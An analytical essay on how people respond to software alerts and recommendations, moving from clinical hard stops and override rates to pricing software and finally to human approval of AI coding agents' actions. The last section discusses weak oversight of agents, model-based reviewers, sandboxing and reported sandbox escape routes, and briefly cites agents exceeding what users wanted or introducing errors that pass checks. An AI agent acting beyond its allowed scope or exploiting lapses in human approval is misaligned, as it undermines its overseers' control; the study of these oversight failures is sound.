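Suppose a hard stop blocks 100 orders in a year, of which 80 are mistakes and 20 are correct. Without the hard stop, clinicians would have dropped ten of the mistaken orders. With it, they drop 60, so the hard stop prevents 50 errors. But they also forget to follow up four of the correct orders, so 64 of the 100 orders are dropped and the compliance rate is 64 per cent.

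Suppose each uncorrected error has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious bleed. The hard stop then prevents one bleed (50 × 0.02). The table compares this with the harm from delays, assuming a serious harm from delay is as bad as a serious bleed. In the last row, only 40 of the 100 orders are mistakes, and clinicians respond to mistaken and correct orders at the same rates as before.

| Mistaken orders | Chance that a delay causes serious harm | Compliance | Bleeds prevented | Harms from delay | Net benefit |
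|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 64% | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 80 | 30% | 64% | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 40 | 10% | 42% | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

The first two rows have the same compliance rate, but the hard stop does good in one and harm in the other.

The Philadelphia trial provides only some of these numbers. At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the hard stop. They dropped 111, so the hard stop accounts for about 85. Excluding the four delays, it prevented at most 81 errors, so a delay would have to be about 20 times as harmful as the average prevented error to cancel out the benefit.

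However, the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients. If the hard stop's effect was the same per patient as per alert, about 19 patients avoided a dangerous combination and four had a delay. A delay would then need to be only about five times as harmful as a dangerous combination for the hard stop to do more harm than good. That threshold would be lower if pharmacists would have corrected some of these orders by phone, or if some of the patients needed both drugs. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year received both, which is sometimes the right treatment, such as in people with HIV.

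David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in an editorial that the delay put these patients at more risk than the interaction did, since the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. Strom and Schinnar leave the question open. They write that settling it would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many were harmed.

### When a hospital's hard stops became dismissible

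*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) also provides evidence of what clinicians do when hard stops disappear. It covers the year from April 2016 at an academic health centre that had recently changed its record software. The centre had previously designated its most severe drug interactions as hard stops, but the new system let clinicians override the alerts for them.

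| Interactions | Overrides | Override rate | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe, formerly hard stops | 193 | 87.3% | 0.5% |
| Other high-priority interactions | 15,125 | 95.8% | 68.7% |

Reviewers found only one of the 193 overrides of the most severe alerts appropriate, so clinicians evidently didn't reserve these overrides for exceptional patients. But the result may partly reflect the reviewers' predetermined criteria, as in the Boston practices, where reviewers judged overrides largely by drug pair.

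In the study, 45.4 per cent of the overrides reviewed were appropriate. That figure is too low for the hospital as a whole, because the reviewers examined every override of a formerly blocked interaction but only 371 of the others. Weighting the two groups by their actual numbers gives about 68 per cent.

Patients received the drug after three-quarters of the reviewed overrides, and 6.9 per cent of those cases involved an injury caused by a drug. The rate was 9.4 per cent after inappropriate overrides and 4.3 per cent after appropriate ones. As in the intensive care studies, some of that gap may exist because reviewers were more likely to fault overrides for sicker patients.

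Edrees and colleagues conclude that the most severe alerts should be stronger. Their data partly support this, because nearly all of the orders were mistakes by the reviewers' criteria. But the data don't show how many patients had waited for a necessary drug under the old hard stops.

### Laboratory tests, where delay costs little

Hard stops are easier to justify when a wrongly blocked order can wait. The Cleveland Clinic began with a soft stop for laboratory tests that a doctor had already ordered that day, but doctors ignored it. In 2011 it started blocking the duplicates and displaying the latest result instead. Doctors accepted this but insisted on being able to call the laboratory for an exception, according to *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014). They used this option for only 3 per cent of their orders.

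In its first two years, the hard stop prevented 11,790 duplicate tests and saved $183,586, about $16 a test, with no reports of harm to patients (Procop 2014). The list of blocked tests grew from a dozen to nearly 1,300, and doctors asked the clinic to remove only a few.

*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared this hard stop with a soft stop, an alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The hard stop prevented 92.3 per cent of duplicates and the soft stop 42.6 per cent. The comparison wasn't randomised. The clinic used only soft stops at its regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice and many handed written orders to a clerk. It didn't want a clerk caught between the doctor and a hard stop. Some of the difference may therefore come from who entered the orders.

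A study of 15 American hospitals found a smaller advantage. It examined tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The test can mislead if the patient has diarrhoea because of a laxative, so the software intervened when a patient had recently taken one or had already had the test. At the hospitals with hard stops, the clinician needed approval, such as another clinician's signature. ACP Gastroenterology's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) gives these results:

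| Hospitals | Tests per 1,000 patient-days, before and after | Unadjusted fall | Adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop (9) | 13.1 → 9.9 | 24% | 33% |
| Soft stop (4) | 10.5 → 7.6 | 28% | 23% |
| Human intervention outside the EHR (2) | 12.6 → 9.9 | 21% | 21% |

The hard stop looks better only after adjustment; before adjustment, testing fell slightly more at the soft-stop hospitals. Because the study had only four soft-stop hospitals and no random assignment, it is weak evidence that the approval requirement made a difference. A soft stop may be enough when clinicians simply don't know about the laxative, because the alert gives them a fact they can act on at once.

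Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared rates of harm, the comparison a hospital most needs when choosing between hard and soft stops.

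Bell and colleagues' 2025 review doesn't fill this gap, because the studies it covered often described their alerts in too little detail to analyse the impact of particular design features. Bell and colleagues also cite the delays in Philadelphia as a warning.

### Ways round the block

A clinician who faces a hard stop may work around it instead of changing the order or making the call. Ten studies in Powers's review reported on users' experience, and three of them found poor acceptance and workarounds. When one hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, the doctors stopped using the template, and documentation didn't improve. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the hard stop. In a third, on a compulsory pain assessment, many clinicians took the fastest route through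 the form even when it left contradictory entries in the record.

False values entered to get past a hard stop can make it look successful, just as relabelled diagnoses could for the antibiotic prompts. The next clinician to read the record may also rely on those false values.

Some workarounds depend on timing. Many hospitals require an expert's approval for certain antibiotics, but some approval programmes close overnight. *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials* describes "stealth dosing", in which doctors place the order after hours. These orders are more likely to be unnecessary or to conflict with guidelines. An interview published by ContagionLive cites a study in which orders for restricted antibiotics peaked just after the restricted hours ended. If a doctor waits until then, the patient gets the drug late and without the expert's check.

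Overrides meant for exceptions can also become routine. Drug cabinets on hospital wards have an override that lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, nurses often use the override when nothing is urgent, sometimes because of queues. One proposed remedy is to allow overrides only for listed medical reasons, which would also help the hospital see why nurses need them.

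Even careful staff use workarounds. In *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017) observed and interviewed 47 staff at a Dutch university hospital and identified 15 reasons for workarounds. One was that the software demanded information that neither the clinician nor the patient had, which training would not fix. They also point out that staff who work around a problem often don't report it, so the designers never learn about it.

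### A password from the pharmacist

Doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan could override an alert about a contraindicated drug combination only by going through a pharmacist, entering a password that changed daily, and selecting a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found that doctors still overrode the alert in 111 of 170 cases (65.3 per cent).

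The log originally contained 1,449 alerts. Some doctors had clicked "cancel" thinking it would dismiss the alert, then found they had cancelled the order. Others cancelled the order, reconsidered, and used a password to order the same drugs again. Nasuhara and colleagues merged these repeat alerts, along with later alerts for the same doctor, patient and drugs. Counting each cancelled order as a success would have made the hard stop look far more effective than it was.

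The most common override was for a statin with a fibrate, another drug that lowers blood fats. Doctors went ahead with that pair 35 times and cancelled it eight times. The medical records showed no harm from any of the 111 overrides. The true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but the result suggests that many of these orders were reasonable and the hospital was blocking too much. The reasons doctors selected don't help to check this, because nearly all of them were "others".

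### When a hard stop is defensible

Strom's example of a good use for a hard-to-override alert is an order of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The harm is severe, almost every such order is a mistake, and acne treatment can wait. Warfarin with the antibiotic is a harder case because the interaction is dangerous but some patients need both drugs, and a few need them the same day.

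Hard stops also have to be rare enough for a pharmacist to answer every call. The alerts that Edrees and colleagues studied included about 220 a year for the most severe interactions, or roughly four a week. If each call took five minutes, these would take a pharmacist about 20 minutes a week. Making all 16,011 alerts hard stops would mean 44 calls and nearly four hours of work a day. Doctors would wait longer for an answer and have more reason to look for a workaround. Reserving hard stops for the top severity tier can keep the number of calls down, but only if that tier stays small.

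Even with few calls, the exception route shouldn't depend on a busy doctor remembering to use it. A hospital could have the EHR hold the blocked order and notify the pharmacist, who would phone the doctor unless the doctor had cancelled it. Where several hours' delay could be dangerous, the hospital can release the drug first and review the order afterwards. To reduce missed orders and delays, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis replaced strict prior approval for some antibiotics in September 2019 with provisional orders, which its specialists review within 24 hours. Patients may get a few unnecessary doses this way, so it suits drugs for which one wrong dose does little harm. For a drug like isotretinoin in pregnancy, the check has to come before the first dose.

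## What does the clinical evidence predict for pricing software?

The clinical evidence suggests that managers will accept most of the prices that software recommends, even though clinicians at many hospitals override more than 90 per cent of alerts. In both cases, people tend to do what takes the least effort. An alert interrupts an order that the doctor has already chosen, so the easiest response is to override it. A manager using pricing software usually starts from the software's price and has to do extra work only if she wants a different one.

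Field evidence from hotels mostly supports this prediction, although the easiest option for managers was often to keep the old price. Managers at the fashion chain Zara rejected recommendations more often than effort alone would predict, apparently because many of them had a different goal from the one the software was designed for.

### Which response takes the least effort?

The least-effort response depends on how the pricing software works.

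| Design | If the user does nothing | Least-effort response |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-stop alert in prescribing software | The order stays unsigned | Override the alert |
| Auto-accept | The recommended price takes effect | Accept the price |
| Prefilled price on a form | The form stays unsubmitted | Accept the price |
| List of prices with an "accept all" button | The review stays unfinished | Accept every price |
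| Recommendation beside the current price | The current price stays | Keep the current price |

The log from the last design is easy to misread. If a manager never opens the software, the log shows many recommendations she didn't follow, although she never considered any of them.

An "accept all" button can make even a short explanation seem like a lot of work. Suppose a property manager reviews 30 recommended rents each morning and disagrees with three. She can accept all 30 with one click. If each rejection takes a minute to explain, rejecting three a day takes about 12 hours over 250 working days. She may well do it for a rent that seems badly wrong, but she has little reason to bother when a rent seems slightly too high.

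Being allowed to override a price is separate from the effort it takes. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants setting prices for a firm chose at the start of each period whether to use an algorithm. One group could override the algorithm's prices at any time, while in the other the algorithm set every price for the period once chosen. Auto-accept falls between the two because the manager can reject any price but has to notice it and step in.

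### Four predictions

The ratings below show how much confidence the clinical evidence justifies before looking at any evidence about prices.

| Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| With auto-accept, most recommended prices take effect, except where managers have strong views | High |
| A prefilled price moves the average price by only part of the difference | Moderate |
| If nobody reads the reasons for rejecting prices, most reasons are filler and acceptance barely changes | High for filler, moderate for acceptance |
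| If a supervisor or the vendor's adviser reviews rejections, managers accept more good prices and more bad ones | Moderate |

Auto-accept should work like the defaults for generic drugs and palliative care consultations, which doctors left in place more than nine times out of ten. Its practical effect could be larger, because a default price takes effect by itself, while a default consultation still needed a specialist with time to visit. Most exceptions should come from managers with firm views about a particular price, just as doctors insisted on one brand of thyroid drug far more often than on other brands.

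The closest clinical evidence on prefilled prices comes from trials of the default number of opioid tablets. In Montoy's trial, each extra tablet in the default added between 0.08 and 0.19 tablets to the average prescription. If prices responded in the same way, raising a prefilled rent from $2,000 to $2,100 would raise the average rent by $8 to $19. Under auto-accept, the rent would rise by the full $100 unless someone intervened.

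The opioid figures may underestimate how often managers will accept a recommended price. Doctors treat enough broken wrists to have a view about the right number of tablets, while a manager may have little idea whether $2,000 or $2,100 is better. A recommended price may also be only a few per cent from the current one, and people are more likely to accept a number close to what they wanted.

The prediction about unread reasons comes mainly from the Riyadh data, where about four in five override reasons were uninformative, and from Strom's trial, where requiring a reason had no detectable effect. A manager who knows that nobody reads her explanations will probably just type "market conditions". It is less certain that managers would accept the recommended price just as often, because a small nuisance matters more when the disagreement is small. A doctor may think her patient needs the painkiller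 despite the warning, but a manager who prefers $2,010 to the recommended $2,020 loses almost nothing by accepting it.

Requiring a reason should have more effect when somebody reviews it. Doctors ordered fewer needless antibiotics and tests in the trials where colleagues could see their justifications, although the accompanying warnings may explain part of the reduction. The Philadelphia hard stop raised compliance but also delayed some necessary drugs. Review adds as much work to a good rejection of the software's recommendation as to a bad one, so it should discourage both unless the reviewer can tell them apart.

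Suppose the software recommends 100 prices, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. A correct decision means accepting a good price or rejecting a bad one.

| | Good prices rejected | Bad prices rejected | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 15 | 75% | 85 |
| Review discourages all rejections equally | 4 | 6 | 90% | 82 |
| Review discourages only mistaken rejections | 4 | 15 | 81% | 91 |

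The review that discourages all rejections equally produces the highest acceptance rate and the fewest correct decisions.

### Hotel managers and the old price

The most detailed field evidence comes from nine hotels, most of them at resorts. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023; final version published January 2026) analyses about 14 months of recommended prices, actual prices and bookings. An outside company's algorithm recommended a price for each room type and arrival date. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, or open further screens and type their own prices. If they did nothing, the old price stayed.

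When managers changed a price that had matched the software's recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly 84 per cent of the time. These cases over-represent managers who were already following the software. Across all the data the rate was 66.5 per cent, ranging from about 50 to 93 per cent between hotels.

But managers changed each price only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once every seven, so there was roughly one price change for every five new recommendations. If 84 per cent of the price changes were copies, managers copied only about 17 in every 100 new recommendations. Both results fit the least-effort account, since leaving the price alone was easiest and copying was the easiest way to change it.

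Garcia and colleagues doubt that managers kept prices steady to avoid annoying guests. Guests can't tell whether a manager copied a new price or worked it out herself, so a fear of annoying them should discourage both kinds of change equally. But in the researchers' model, working out a price was about ten times as burdensome for managers as considering the recommendation. That ratio comes from fitting the model to the managers' choices, so it depends on the model being roughly right.

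Hotel managers were more likely to copy large changes, and did so 95 per cent of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 per cent. This seems at odds with the least-effort account, which predicts more editing when a default is far from what people wanted. The likely explanation is that large changes prompted busy managers to act, and busy managers have the least time to work out a price of their own. The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1 per cent if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and above 11 per cent if it had moved by more than 10 per cent.

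When managers typed their own price, it moved by about 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent change in the recommendation. This slope is much steeper than those in the opioid studies, but it doesn't test the prediction about prefilled prices, because a local festival, for example, would raise the recommended price and also lead many managers to raise prices without any advice.

Garcia and colleagues infer from the 0.72 figure that managers expected the software to exaggerate. In their model, the software's designer wants managers to update prices more often, so the designer overstates each change to get their attention. They estimate that the algorithm multiplies changes by about 1.2. If it calculates that a €100 room should cost €110, it recommends €112. A manager who copies its recommendations therefore charges too much when the price should rise and too little when it should fall. But the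 researchers had no access to the algorithm, so managers may simply have preferred smaller changes.

Even so, by the model's estimates, the hotels would have earned more by letting the algorithm set every price. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the losses from mispricing by 1 to 3 per cent, while full automation would have reduced them by 4 to 36 per cent. About 80 per cent of the gain would have come from changing prices more often.

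The managers knew more than the algorithm. The pooled estimates imply that the algorithm's information accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the best price, although the paper's text gives a figure below 20 per cent. But managers rarely took the time to use what they knew. Some pricing companies offer a compromise in which the software applies price changes within a set range and sends anything outside it to a person for approval.

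### Why Zara's managers cut prices anyway

During Zara's clearance sales, one manager for each country decides how far to cut prices, usually every week. Zara introduced software that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, but managers could override it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined the winter 2010 sale. Managers followed 61.0 per cent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4 per cent in franchise countries. The paper also cites a consumer electronics company where, after a year, staff were overriding the inventory software more than 80 per cent of the time.

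Zara's low rates partly reflect a difference in goals between its managers and the software. Managers had tried to sell nearly all their stock by the end of the sale before the software arrived, and they seem to have kept doing so. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median cut managers chose was 19.9 per cent. Each extra week the stock would take to sell out made an override about 1 percentage point more likely. As with the thyroid drug, people with a firm preference were more willing to depart from the software's proposal.

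The results on workload are mixed. If managers wanted to save effort, they should have followed more advice when they had more prices to set. In franchise countries, each additional price category made an override 1.5 percentage points less likely, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. But in countries with Zara's own shops, it made an override 2.6 points more likely.

However, an override could save work later. Zara's rules don't let merged price categories split again, so a manager who cuts the €19.95 tops to €14.95 can combine them with the tops already at that price and have one fewer decision to make each week. When managers overrode the software, they typically ended up with one category fewer than it recommended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to attachment to the old way of setting prices. But managers had merged categories under the old way too, to reduce their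 workload, so habit and saved effort are hard to separate.

Zara later changed what the software displayed. In 2011 it began showing managers the revenue measure that the software maximised, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own shops. Neither change made it easier to accept a price, so better information alone can apparently raise acceptance.

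That estimate has weaknesses. Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, and the managers in the comparison countries had helped to improve the software's display. Adherence rose most among franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell among those who had followed it most. Part of this pattern may just be extreme rates returning towards the average.

The higher adherence in countries with Zara's own shops slightly supports the prediction about reviewed rejections. The managers for those countries worked at Zara's headquarters, where colleagues used the same software and could compare experiences. But they also had to use the software, while franchises could set prices without it, so the difference may have little to do with colleagues. Neither Zara nor the hotels tested a reason field that nobody reads, so that prediction still rests on the clinical evidence.

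### Auto-accept and reviewed rejections in rental housing

RealPage, a rental software company, let clients accept its recommended rents automatically but reviewed their rejections, according to the US government's amended antitrust complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025). Property managers could accept many rents at once, but had to give "specific business commentary" for each one they rejected, even if they only wanted to keep yesterday's rent. A pricing adviser, usually from RealPage, read the comments and referred disagreements to the property manager's regional manager. By default, the auto-accept setting allowed changes of up to 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week, and RealPage trained its advisers to persuade clients to switch it on and widen the limits. RealPage replies that its customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and are never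 punished for declining them. Managers could have had that discretion and still found it easier to accept. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may offer auto-accept only if customers set the limits themselves. It may not impede or discourage overrides or reward customers for accepting prices, though landlords may still record why they rejected them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July, would bar it from using outside software that requires or pays it to accept recommended rents, unless the software complies with the RealPage judgment.

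### Where prices differ from prescriptions

A hospital gains little when a doctor follows a mistaken alert, but a pricing vendor may benefit when a manager accepts its price, even if the price is wrong. The hotels paid their vendor a fixed fee, but it advertised its customers' revenue gains, so it had a reason to want managers to use its prices. A vendor in that position may design the screen so that accepting is the easiest choice. Its advisers are also poorly placed to judge whether a manager was right to reject a price.

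Managers get feedback that doctors often lack. They may see bookings or sales within days, while a doctor may never learn that a patient bled at home. This feedback should help managers learn which recommendations to reject, but they see only what happened at the price they chose. A hotel may be full because the price was right or because it was too low. At Zara, showing managers the revenue figure made no detectable difference until they had something to compare it with.

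The harm also falls on different people. A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert endangers a patient she is responsible for. If a property manager accepts a rent that is too high, the tenant pays for the mistake and the landlord may profit. The manager therefore has more reason to look for errors that leave apartments empty than for errors that raise rents. The hotel managers showed no sign of such a bias, since they copied increases and decreases at almost the same rate. But hotel guests can often book elsewhere, while a tenant facing a higher renewal rent may have to move.

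The hardest difference to deal with is that people disagree about what makes a price correct. Some prices are wrong by any standard, such as the $23 million textbook that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention as a failure of automatic pricing. But the rent that earns a landlord the most may differ from the rent that fills the building, and both may be higher than tenants would pay if landlords competed harder. In the example of 100 recommendations, a different set of prices could count as good under each standard. Garcia and colleagues judged prices by the hotel's profit, so their case for automation doesn't show that guests would be better off.

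### What an acceptance rate shows

An acceptance rate may not show whether people or software set the prices, because it depends on how closely a price must match the recommendation to count as accepted. RealPage has argued that its customers "regularly exercise that discretion in practice", and figures in the complaint published in the Federal Register partly support this. Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords accepted an average of 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases, counting a rent as accepted if it was within 1 per cent of the recommendation. But nearly 60 per cent of rents were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent. The government presents these wider measures as evidence of the software's influence.

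The wider measures can count managers who ignored the software as accepting its recommendation. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,040, a manager who keeps the old rent is within 2 per cent of the recommendation, so she counts as accepting it under both wider definitions.

The strict measure can miss the software's influence. If a manager plans to charge $2,000, sees a recommendation of $2,100 and settles on $2,070, she counts as rejecting the recommendation, even though the software raised her price by $70.

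The rate also depends on which cases are counted. The hotel managers copied the recommendation in 84 per cent of cases if researchers count only price changes, but in about 17 per cent if they count every new recommendation. Companies should report prices that took effect through auto-accept separately, because a person may never have looked at them.

Neither an acceptance rate nor an override rate shows how much judgement went into the decisions. A high acceptance rate may come from users clicking "accept all" every morning. A low rate isn't proof of careful judgement either. Zara's managers overrode a large share of recommendations, apparently often out of habit, although the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent in a pilot in two countries.

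An acceptance rate is more useful when compared with another than on its own. If a company adds a review step without changing the recommendations and acceptance jumps, managers are probably responding to the step. If managers accept obvious mistakes as readily as sensible prices, their approval provides little protection, whatever the overall rate. To measure the software's influence directly, a company could ask some managers to enter their own price before they see the recommendation, then record how much they change it.

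## What does the clinical evidence predict for approving AI agents' actions?

The clinical evidence suggests that people will approve nearly everything an AI agent asks permission to do, and so far they have. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study that replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, 86 per cent of testers approved the command.

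The clinical evidence is also a good guide to how users get around annoying prompts. It gives less reason to expect people to read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, and an experiment that varied the number of prompts found no sign that they did.

### A request in the middle of a task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits a file, then stops and asks to run a command. The developer has seen 20 similar requests that morning and can approve this one with one keystroke.

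A doctor who overrides an alert is doing much the same thing as a developer who approves a permission prompt, because both are dismissing an interruption so that work can continue. The approval rate for permission prompts therefore corresponds to the override rate for alerts.

| | Clinical alert | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the action | The doctor | The agent |
| What the message contains | A specific danger | Usually just the proposed action |
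| Least-effort response | Override | Approve |
| Work involved in refusing | Finding another drug | Redirecting the agent or doing the step by hand |

The first two rows suggest that approving an agent's command may involve less judgement than overriding an alert. A doctor who overrides an alert has at least thought about her own order, and the alert describes what could go wrong. The developer may never have considered the command before being asked to approve it, and she has to find any problem herself.

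An ordinary permission prompt is a soft stop, but because the agent waits for an answer, it works like a hard stop while the developer is away. Some products offer several levels of restriction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which found approval prompts in 15 production systems, lists four settings for administrators of the coding tool Cursor: allow, warn, require a further step, or deny.

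Other designs treat silence as approval, as auto-accept does in pricing software. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched a web agent carry out tasks, and letting the playback continue counted as approval.

The clinical evidence supports five predictions about permission prompts, some more strongly than others:

- Users will approve nearly all prompts when prompts are frequent and mostly harmless. This has the strongest support.
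- Experienced users will rely more on automatic approval. The support is indirect, because clinicians usually can't switch alerts off, but changing one setting can save a developer hundreds of clicks.
- Making users give a reason for each approval will change few decisions, as in Strom's trial with warfarin and painkillers.
- Removing harmless prompts will help more than adding a reason box. It will certainly save time, but the evidence that it restores attention is weak.
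- Hard blocks will stop more dangerous actions but will also cause delays and workarounds.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93 per cent. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted prompts, so the rate may not have risen. Both figures are similar to the override rates of 91 per cent at the ten American sites and 95.2 per cent in Riyadh.

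A careful reviewer might approve just as many requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI model that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It approved 99.1 per cent of real requests from OpenAI's internal use but refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The products and the requests differ, but the result shows that a very high approval rate doesn't have to mean inattention.

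As with the 1,000 clinical alerts, we can't tell careful users from inattentive ones by the refusal rate alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous actions. Claude Code users refuse about 30 in 1,000, and those refusals could include all 10 dangerous actions or none, because users also refuse harmless actions when they want the work done differently.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, a far higher share than for individual actions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also contains more choices to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

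In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read an agent's requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. About 77 per cent said they take more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If they are as careful as they say, they could approve nearly all requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones.

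Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices approved actions without close review more often than the rest. They may use agents more and so hear about more incidents, but knowing the risk evidently wasn't enough to make them careful.

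### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Inserting a dangerous request is the most direct way to find out whether users would notice one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

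Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If both the tester and the model had reviewed each command, and either could block it, the share caught would have been 89.6 per cent, barely higher than with the model alone.

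Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers, because those who click fastest may also see the most prompts. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. This high early approval rate fits the least-effort account, although some testers may have been used to such prompts before the study.

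The study may underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers' own files weren't at risk. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted customers to adopt, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes similar tests as a regular check on human approval. The software would give reviewers faulty proposals and block those proposals before they took effect. A company could also record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Those records are easier to collect, but a quick approval may come from an expert who recognised a safe command at once.

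Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of whether they have caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. They readily noticed errors that made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the errors and remained highly confident. A permission prompt for a bad command usually resembles the cases they missed, because nothing has failed yet.

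### Experienced users approve more automatically

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

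That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence that users are catching dangerous actions. Someone who approves each step can refuse one instead of interrupting, so interruptions should rise when the approval prompts stop. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up long before 750 sessions, which would distort the comparison.

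The prediction about experience therefore holds for the settings people choose, but it's less clear that their attention declines. About a third of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but some of them may have learned which requests are safe to skim.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of finished code changes proposed by AI agents, all by 400 repeat reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8 per cent in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell.

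Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting into the habit of approving, because justified trust should not have reduced their effort. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but the two increase together, so they are hard to separate over seven months.

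### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

A sandbox is a restricted area where an agent can work without asking for permission, because the operating system blocks its access to other files and unapproved websites. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use.

Sandboxing would leave 160 of the 1,000 prompts in the example. If these included all ten dangerous requests, the dangerous share would rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 16. If they also included all 30 requests that users refuse, the approval rate would fall from 97 to 81 per cent even if nobody read more carefully. A lower approval rate after sandboxing therefore wouldn't prove that users were paying more attention.

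Sandboxing an AI agent has an advantage over deleting a weak clinical alert because the sandbox still limits the damage the agent can do, while nothing replaces the alert. The protection is incomplete, however. Anthropic revised its designs after failures that included permitted routes out of the sandbox, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

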